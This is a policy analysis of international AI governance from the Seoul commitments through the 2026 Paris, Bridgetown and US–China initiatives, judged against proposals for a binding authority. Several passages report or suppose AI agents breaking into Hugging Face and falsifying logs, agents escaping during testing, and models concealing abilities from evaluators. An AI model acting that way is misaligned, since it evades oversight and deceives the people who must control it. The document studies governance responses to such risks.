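Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. It compares this ability with a threshold it wrote itself. If the model crosses the threshold, the company may add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain questions, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has to stop only if it concludes that no safeguards would be enough. An outside expert who knew about the test and disagreed could criticise the company publicly. Under MIRI's draft agreement, by contrast, the company would have needed outside approval before training the model.

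The promise not to develop is weaker than the promise not to deploy. Companies must assess a model before they release it, but before and during training they must do so only "as appropriate". A company that waits until training is over will discover any danger after the model already exists, and can then only stop further work and withhold release.

Under the commitments, a company could consult its government about the thresholds, reject the advice and still keep its promise. This is a weaker requirement than the one reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, which described the thresholds as "agreed-upon" and said the companies would coordinate with governments to define them. The signatories may also change their approach to any commitment as the science develops, as long as they publish the change and their reasons.

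There are good reasons to let companies lead on some of this. They know their models best, and in 2024 few governments had staff who could have written a sensible threshold. Yoshua Bengio, then leading the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models. But a company has the most to lose from stopping just when the pledge would require it to. A competitor's promise offers little reassurance, because nobody outside that competitor can check whether it has applied its thresholds honestly.

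#### What became of them

The ministers' plan seems to have lapsed. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains a threshold or mentions the plan to find one. The Paris signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments that came from them, but did not say whether anyone had prepared the proposals the ministers had hoped to consider by then.

The companies did more of what they had promised. By February 2025 further organisations had joined the original 16, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reported that many signatories had also met their commitments by the Paris summit, though none presented its framework there and most promoted products instead. But publishing a framework is easier than following it, and a company's written account of when it would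 stop is little evidence of whether it would.

In New Delhi, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI at work and to extend testing to more languages, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). Better testing in Hindi or Swahili could well reveal weaknesses that English tests miss, but these commitments did not renew or strengthen the pledge to stop.

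The lapse of the ministers' plan also weakened the companies' pledge. The companies had said that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that their home governments have joined. If governments had agreed on a threshold for models that can copy themselves, for example, every company that signed the pledge would have been expected to adopt it. Outsiders could then have compared each framework with a common standard, instead of measuring each company against its own commitments.

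### Paris

The third summit was much larger and had a different purpose. Bletchley had been limited to about 100 people, while the French government invited more than 1,000 and announced over €109 billion of investment in French AI. The statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and the public interest. Some signatories launched a platform to support public-interest AI. All of them reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue, which was the statement's firmest language on international governance.

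By the Paris summit in February 2025, frontier risk had nearly disappeared from the declarations. The Paris statement's paragraph on trust and safety refers back to Bletchley and Seoul, but the only risks the signatories promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", such as false or manipulated content.

At least on the European side, the talks started from the premise that the statement would be non-binding. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the European Commission told member states in November 2024 that any summit statement would be a non-binding instrument. The member states did not discuss drafts until January.

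#### Why the United States did not sign

The American government gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reported that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance came closest to a public explanation in his speech at the summit. He told the other leaders that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to The Spectator's *Read*, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

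Vance's speech is good evidence of American hostility to regulation, and better evidence than the refusal to sign, because the statement contained no regulation. It set no limits on development, provided for no inspectors, and contained less about safety than the Bletchley text that the previous administration had endorsed.

#### Why Britain did not sign

The British government gave almost the opposite reason. It agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. Five months later, a government minister repeated this in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025) and added that Britain had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

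Some people doubted Britain's explanation. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to tell what in the text the government disagreed with. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States. Others agreed that the text was too weak. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, had urged countries not to sign because it was so vague, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

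Britain's stated reason is harder to believe because a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has no more practical detail on global governance and does not mention national security. Perhaps the government had lowered its expectations of these texts by then. But Britain has made the same choice as the United States at all four summits. This is consistent with the suspicion that it followed Washington, but does not prove it.

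### New Delhi

At the fourth summit, the United States and Britain rejoined the countries endorsing the declaration, alongside China. The declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) does not call on participants to do anything. They "take note" of a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful AI projects, a network of scientific institutions and several sets of guidance, and "recognize" a few other items. "Voluntary" appears ten times in about three pages, while "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear.

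The section of the New Delhi declaration closest to Bletchley's concerns is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, participants agree that better understanding "potential security aspects" "remains important", and recognise the importance of industry-led voluntary measures. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this as a shift from existential risk at Bletchley to secure and trusted AI in New Delhi.

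#### What changed during the drafting

According to DGA Group, an advisory firm, negotiators renamed a proposed shared collection of testing tools from the "AI Safety Commons" to the "Trusted AI Commons". They also dropped the term "inclusivity", although it had been central to Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech. DGA Group thinks outside pressure softened the text.

These changes must have come early. A revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), reached EU member states on 10 February, nine days before the summit met to endorse it. It matches the final text almost word for word and already has the new name for the commons. The only differences are spelling and grammar corrections and the draft's blanks where the list of countries would go. So the leaders did not weaken the text at the summit, and the draft does not show who asked for the earlier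 changes. The loss of "inclusivity" fits the objections that the United States reportedly had in Paris, which suggests US influence, but other governments may also have wanted the change.

The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some of the initiatives because it thought they duplicated work at the UN.

#### What the wording bought

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the summit that his government would "totally reject" global governance of AI. The United States endorsed the declaration anyway. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. If so, the declaration probably repeats the word "voluntary" because the United States would not have endorsed it otherwise.

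American pressure only partly explains the change of subject. Brookings also attributes it to countries that fear being shut out of AI by cost, regulation or systems that do not suit their needs. For such countries, a declaration about computing power and skills is more useful than one about models their companies cannot build. India had reasons to write such a declaration regardless of what the United States wanted.

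Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported that critics thought the result too generic to protect the public, and DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) described "gaping silences". For anyone hoping for an exit from AI risk, a more specific disappointment is that the United States and China endorsed the same text at only two of the four summits, Bletchley and New Delhi, and neither text contains a threshold or a plan to find one. The Seoul ministers did have such a plan, but China did not join it.

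#### How many endorsed it

Published counts range from 86 to 91 because they were made on different dates and don't all include the two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

| Count | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian government, 21 February 2026 | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| List on an Indian embassy's website, which adds Bangladesh | 87 | 2 | 89 |
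| Indian government, 24 February 2026, which adds Costa Rica and Guatemala | 89 | 2 | 91 |

The first figure comes from India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and the last from IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Reports of 86 usually leave out the organisations, while DFRLab and DGA Group give the intermediate total of 89. The 91 already include the United States, although Brookings writes that the country "joined 91 countries and international organizations", which taken literally would make 92.

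### The case for the summits

People who defend the summits can point to the AI safety institutes that were set up around them. At Bletchley, the United States announced that it would create an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). Britain set up an institute too. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to coordinate such work. Their agreement, published by the UK government as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), became the basis for an international network of institutes. The ministers also planned for the institutes to share test data and develop common testing guidelines.

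The institutes still exist, though the enthusiasm for safety that produced them has faded. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The United States later renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Brookings reported in March 2026 that the center still convened the network. Around the time of the Paris summit, China announced that it had a counterpart, though CSIS noted that it works rather differently.

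This is an achievement, because any international authority would need people who can test frontier models, and in 2023 hardly any government employed them. But the ministers gave the institutes no right to demand a model, and the companies pledged only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". An institute that found a dangerous ability could warn the developer and its own government, but nothing agreed at the summits would let it delay a release or stop a training run.

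The other main product is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio leads, separate from the UN panel he co-chairs. An interim version was ready for Seoul. The first full report involved more than a hundred people and came out a week before the Paris summit, and Bengio presented the next one in New Delhi. According to Brookings, the 2026 report covers AI agents, evaluation methods, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises specific precautions if a model shows a specific ability. It also acknowledges immature tests and gaps in the evidence.

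The report has therefore continued to address the question that the Seoul ministers meant to answer. Scientists can describe where a threshold might lie and how to test for it, but they cannot adopt one on governments' behalf. Their work would save time if governments ever returned to the plan. Loss of control came up often at side events in New Delhi, where Bengio presented these findings, but was largely absent from the leaders' public discussions, according to DGA Group.

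Some European officials told CSIS after Paris that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could focus on the UN and other existing bodies. But the summits have continued, and Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in 2027. The United Arab Emirates will host the one after that.

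## The 2026 calls for common testing and an international institution

After Seoul, the summit declarations no longer included capability thresholds. Thresholds reappeared in a political text in September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and requests from the heads of several AI companies for slower development. Within nine weeks, Finland and Norway issued a call to other governments, France got governments and companies to support another, and the UN and Barbados issued a third. The texts mention several things an international authority would need, such as independent tests and a way to shut models down, but they give nobody the power to require them.

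### The Finland–Norway call

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at UN headquarters on 21 September. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders call on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together once a model crosses a capability threshold.

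The word "mandatory" is odd here because the leaders are asking companies, not lawmakers. A company can make a test compulsory for its own staff and later drop the rule. The leaders also want evaluators to have "sufficient access", which goes beyond the Seoul pledge, where companies only had to consider outside evaluations. But the tests would come before release, not before training.

"Enable verification" is similarly open, since an institution could do this by sending its own inspectors or merely by publishing methods for others to use. Some news reports made the proposal sound firmer than it is. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* described a body that would set binding standards and carry out checks. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), published by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, included a summary in which the body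 would summon states that cross the limits. The English text provides only for a meeting of states about a threshold.

#### Why a meeting is weaker than an order

Suppose governments have agreed to treat a model's ability to copy itself to other computers as a threshold, and tests show that a company's new model can do this. Somebody would have to tell the institution, which would then invite governments to meet. They might or might not agree on a recommendation. The company's home government would then decide whether to act under its own law, and the company could continue its work throughout this process.

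An order to halt stops the work before governments argue about whether it may resume. That matters because a training run may last only a few weeks. A meeting would still be useful, since the company's government could no longer claim ignorance and other governments could prepare a joint response. But a capability threshold gives a later warning than a cap on computing, which applies before anyone has built the model. The leaders also left the thresholds undefined (Hindustan Times, 2026).

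#### The comparison with the atomic energy agency

Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites, so the comparison suggests a stronger institution than the text requires.

Stubb also prefers something like the IAEA, inside the UN. But according to the Romanian news site DCNews, he told Politico that the sponsors had to keep their options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it came under the UN. DCNews took this as a reference to President Trump's reluctance about the UN. Støre said he would be glad to see the G7, or the G20 under Britain's 2027 presidency, take up the subject, because both groups are more focused than the UN.

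This flexibility makes sense when the most important governments have yet to join, though the choice of forum would affect who has a say. The G7 includes neither China nor India. The G20 includes both, along with the United States, but it has no inspectors.

Stubb and Støre were also not asking for a halt. Stubb said countries could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and he preferred cooperation, whereas in the exit plans countries would cooperate in order to slow development down. Støre came a little closer to those plans when he said development must proceed at a pace that allows people to keep control. Neither man predicts an apocalypse. The dangers Stubb named were biological weapons designed with AI, cyberattacks by autonomous agents and robots that kill without a human command.

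#### Is an appeal worth the effort?

When NRK asked what an appeal changes, Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, did not claim that it changed much. He said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool they had, because a few companies in a few countries control frontier AI.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks they do have a choice. He told reporters that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, and that the EU and the United States could instead enforce existing European legislation and laws against computer attacks, and hold developers liable. He thinks the prospect of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

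Spielkamp is probably right that enforcement would be faster, and governments could start it while they negotiate. It might well make companies more careful about tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But laws against computer attacks apply once an attack has happened, and neither the EU nor the United States can enforce its laws against a secret project in China.

### The Paris Call

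France did not join the call in September. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that it may have wanted to lead its own initiative. Two days after the launch, the UN Security Council met on AI at France's initiative. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also asked for verification that would let states see what frontier models can do and check whether others keep their commitments.

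On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants in Paris and by video, including the leaders of seven companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI were among them. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the undertakings as the French presidency described them:

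| Who | What they undertook |
|---|---|
| Governments, developers and researchers | Create a common framework for evaluating and managing risks |
| | Publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, in a public repository |
| | Improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents |
| | Study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation |
| Developers | Inform the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks |
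| | Make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate the models |
| | Set up means of interrupting the models |
| | Strengthen internal oversight |
| Governments | Open confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| | Clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders |

The French presidency called this the first declaration to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response. Companies had already made joint promises in a separate text in Seoul, but in Paris they signed the same text as governments.

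The evaluations are to cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats. They would build on the network of government testing institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit. A public repository would be an improvement because outsiders could compare results across companies. But it would not contain the most sensitive results, which may matter most to an authority deciding whether to stop a model.

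#### Who could use the off switch

The developers' undertaking would help an authority, because a developer that cannot interrupt its model cannot obey an order to halt it. But in the French presidency's account, the developer has no duty to use the mechanism in any particular situation, and nobody else may use it. The undertaking also applies to models in operation, so a company could install a reliable off switch for its current model and continue to train a more dangerous one.

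The switch also would not work on copies that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. Mistral AI has released many of its models for download. The French presidency's account includes no pledge like the one companies made in Seoul to stop developing a model if its risks are too high.

The channels for whistleblowers may be more useful to an exit plan. Negotiators dropped whistleblower protection from the Council of Europe convention. The channels would help an employee who reports a company to the government, but an employee on a secret government project would have to report the project to that same government.

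#### No timetable and no penalties

The French presidency's communiqué did not specify a timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). Macron suggested a possible penalty two weeks later. He told the Bridgetown summit by video that companies should have to accept the call's principles as a condition of market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

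So far that condition is only Macron's proposal. If the EU adopted it, the condition could pressure companies whose own governments had refused to sign, which would be close to penalizing non-members. It would have little effect on a military laboratory, or on a company that kept its best model for internal research, because neither needs customers.

Common evaluations also need not lead to common rules. Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported closer exchanges on risk assessment, but stressed after the meeting that states could monitor models in different ways.

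### The Bridgetown summit

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* reports that, according to UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, 135 countries had mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches that September, up from nearly 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

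According to Arab News, Guterres asked states to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by "independent and credible oversight". At the end of the summit, he described the call from Bridgetown more cautiously, as a request that states "begin discussions" on a framework, which a state could do without agreeing to anything.

#### Neither a treaty nor a regulation

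Before the summit, Gill said that the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation, as HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported. It would help countries build their own safety systems. He told Goldberg that these could share some features:

- common terms and comparable evaluations;
- lessons from serious incidents and near misses;
- stronger national capacity to test models;
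- safeguards that are compatible across borders and that independent parties can verify.

Countries would also prepare for the remaining risks, for example through insurance. Insurance is sensible for a cyberattack on a bank, but it cannot help with human extinction, the danger that exit plans address, because nobody could pay compensation for it.

Guterres thought countries could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. Oversight could be the most important part of the proposal, depending on who does it. An international body would have some of the authority that exit plans call for, whereas having each country appoint its own overseer would resemble the Council of Europe convention. National oversight seems more likely, because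 Guterres told the summit that he did not assume a one-size-fits-all model, as WAM (2026) reported, and spoke of strengthening national approaches.

#### What smaller countries wanted

Gill argued that AI risks also arise far from the frontier, wherever people use the technology without adequate safeguards. He cited figures from the *World Development Report 2026* showing 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A government without such a team has good reason to ask for help responding to incidents before asking for a cap on AI training.

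Mottley made the summit's most forceful demands. She wanted an AI laboratory to pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and she wanted her government to be able to switch off any system it buys, as a condition of the purchase. A government would control this off switch, unlike the one in the Paris Call. But it would cover only the systems Barbados had bought, and the developer could continue to run and improve the same model elsewhere.

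The hosts' closing statement was a political call without firm funding, according to the Berliner Zeitung. Guterres had proposed a fund to help countries build AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the statement named no donors. The organisers had also kept military AI off the agenda.

#### One year to agree

Gill named three occasions in 2027 when governments could take the work further: the UN dialogue in New York in May, the Swiss AI summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. If the year runs from Guterres's speech, it will end before the G20 leaders meet. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. He promised to advise his successor to make the subject a priority, but the UN had not chosen a successor at the time of the summit.

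A year is very little time for this kind of diplomacy. Shortly before the summit, governments extended their Geneva talks on autonomous weapons until 2028. States might agree on a framework of shared terms and testing methods within a year, because they would give up little by accepting it. Agreement on an overseer with access to laboratories would probably take much longer.

### Who joined each text

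Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries first signed the Finland–Norway call, according to the Finnish president's office (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so reports of 22 states overstate the number. By 21 November, Gill counted 32 states and the Commission.

For the Paris Call, Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers on the same date. Two days later, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Another country and company may have joined in between, or the two men may have counted differently, since one country can have two leaders.

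| Country | Finland–Norway call | Paris Call | Bridgetown summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not signed by 24 September | Treasury secretary attended on 9 November | Senior diplomat expected; no known commitment |
| China | Not signed by 24 September | Not among the governments listed as attending | Experts expected; no known commitment |
| Britain | Not signed by 24 September | Prime minister took part by video | No position reported |
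| France | Not signed by 24 September | Host | Macron sent a video message |
| India | Not signed by 24 September | Not among the governments listed as attending | No position reported |

Macron wrote after the Paris meeting that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). But accounts of the meeting do not name the United States among the signatories. In an article that the Berliner Zeitung cited, Gill and Renata Dwan noted that neither the United States nor China had backed earlier central safety initiatives. Both countries did endorse the Bletchley Declaration, so Gill and Dwan may have had the two calls of that autumn in mind.

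Britain seems to have stayed out of the first call because its prime minister preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, according to ChannelNews. In November, Andy Burnham offered the Paris meeting the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of the G20 presidency. All five countries in the table belong to the G20, so he can at least raise the question there with the governments that had not backed the Finland–Norway call by late September.

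## The United States–China dialogue and incident channel

Neither the United States nor China appears to have signed the Finland–Norway call or the Paris Call. But in September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The agreement is very short, taking up three sentences in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese summary of the summit.

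The channel still deserves attention because MIRI's 2025 draft would put the United States and China in charge of the authority, and most other agreements lack the consent of at least one of them. The texts both have endorsed, such as the New Delhi declaration, commit them to almost nothing.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies. On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation covered only that decision and gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance, but both governments put it in writing.

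The talks then lapsed. President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the following week the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). The dialogue would be the first under his administration, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted.

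The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in New York and Washington. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said the dialogue came under the two countries' trade consultations, which Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead. Both governments called the November meeting the "next" exchange, although some reports placed the first talks in November.

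### Two accounts of the agreement

The American account is in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The table uses the fact sheet's wording as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua.

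| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Incident channel | Bilateral channel for SI incidents | Bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
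| Term for the technology | Leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two accounts agree on nearly everything except the dialogue's name. The American name could mislead readers of the exit plans, where "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not show that the governments have agreed to discuss the danger the plans address. They may still discuss part of it. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has suggested uncontrollable autonomous agents as a topic, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

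Neither account defines an incident or describes any requirement to report one. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but not that it would have to. A government that kept quiet about a dangerous accident would therefore not break any promise in either account.

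The leaders also described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Washington, Xi said that AI development must always stay under human control. China wants such talks to lead to global governance under the UN, but the White House rejects global governance.

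### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing practices would be more useful than exchanging views, and fairly easy to accept, because a government can explain how it tests models without revealing what its models can do.

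Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks. Xinhua's account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

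Bessent described a more specific result on television the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, by the US government's broadcaster VOA.

The Straits Times also quoted Bessent giving two versions of the agreement, one in which humans take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes and another in which no "major military operation" begins without a human. If a commander ordered an attack and an AI system then chose the targets by itself, that would satisfy only the second version. It is therefore hard to say that the new understanding goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons but had public wording that both governments had confirmed.

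The dialogue was due to meet separately. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had chosen 27 November and were settling the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether this session took place or produced anything. The Shenzhen meeting might count as the promised November exchange, since Bessent had linked the two, but the Chinese account of that meeting included no new details about how the channel would work.

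### What a working channel would need

If AI agents escaped during testing at an American company and broke into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier, engineers in China would see an intrusion from American servers and might conclude that the United States was preparing an attack. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not deliberate. He thought a hotline could be a step in the right direction.

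For the channel to help, the company would have to notice the escape and tell the American government. An official would then have to decide that it was serious enough to report, and somebody in China would have to receive, understand and believe the message. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA he thought the governments would need reporting rules for companies, an agreed threshold and probably technical staff. He also thought the channel's durability would depend on how they protected sensitive information. Only some of the reporting rules clearly exist.

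#### Reporting by companies

California's 2025 law SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. In China, rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

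A report that can take fifteen days would arrive far too late to prevent a misunderstanding during an attack, and it goes to a state office, while the federal government would operate the channel. The Chinese rules are faster, but they were written for network failures and attacks, so they might not cover a developer that discovers in a laboratory test that its model is deceiving its evaluators. Triolo said both governments would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, which suggests he does not consider the existing rules sufficient.

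#### A threshold for warning the other side

If the threshold for reporting an incident is too low, officials will receive so many messages that they may miss an important one, but if it is too high, they won't use the channel until after the damage has occurred. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. According to Stan, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

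These suggestions would lead to different results:

| Incident | Triolo's trigger | Chan's focus | American proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents enter a foreign company's website but do no damage | Warning | No warning | Probably no warning |
| An accidental AI cyberattack shuts down a foreign hospital | Warning | Warning | Probably a warning |
| A developer finds that its unreleased model conceals its abilities | No warning | No warning | Depends on the government's judgement |

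The last case matters most for an exit from AI risk, because it is the only one in which a warning could come before anyone outside the laboratory is affected. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, came closest to including it when she divided possible incidents into deliberate attacks that use AI, and accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. But a developer has strong reasons to conceal unexpected behaviour, and its government may not want a rival to know about it either.

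#### People who can answer

EconoTimes noted that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Triolo suggested that staff could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Both countries could start with existing institutions, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and its counterpart in China. Technical staff would not be enough in the most serious cases. Sisson thought that both leaders should be told quickly of any incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

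Attaching the dialogue to the trade talks helps because Bessent and He can reach their leaders quickly, but it also means a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the incident channel also depended on the trade relationship, it could fail during a crisis, when the two governments would need it most. The Chinese and American militaries have separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which might provide another route, though Xinhua did not connect it to AI.

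#### Protection of secrets

A government that receives a warning needs enough detail to believe it, because an attacker would also say that the incident was an accident. Records of what the agents did would be better evidence, but they could reveal the model's abilities and the weaknesses it exploited. The records may also be unreliable. VOA reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

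To help the other side trace the agents, the government that suffered the break-in might also have to disclose secret information about which of its systems they had entered. The two governments could agree in advance on what a warning must contain and how the recipient may use it, but neither summary of the September agreement includes such rules.

### How much more the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each government therefore has a reason to avoid limits on its own development, which could end the US lead or keep China behind.

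The events of November support him. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures. After the trip, Trump said the two countries could establish safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Someone who believes this could easily accept a hotline but would probably not accept a cap on training.

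The Chinese economist Cui Fan thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Chan told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve the talks. Chan still considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about Trump's motives, the talks could become harder were China to catch up.

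Others see the arrangement as a beginning. Sisson expected no major breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. An article from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. McGuire partly agrees. He thinks the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, a modest step that makes rivals less suspicious of each other.

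These views are compatible in the short term. They differ more on what the channel could lead to, which depends partly on how the two governments use it. If one government reported an embarrassing accident at one of its own companies before the other discovered it, the other would have some reason to trust its later warnings. An unused channel would provide little evidence, because silence could mean either that no accident had happened or that someone was hiding one.

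Even a good record of warnings would cover only what each government chose to disclose. MIRI's draft would also require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve the larger training runs. A government could be willing to report accidents and still refuse to let its rival's inspectors into its data centres.

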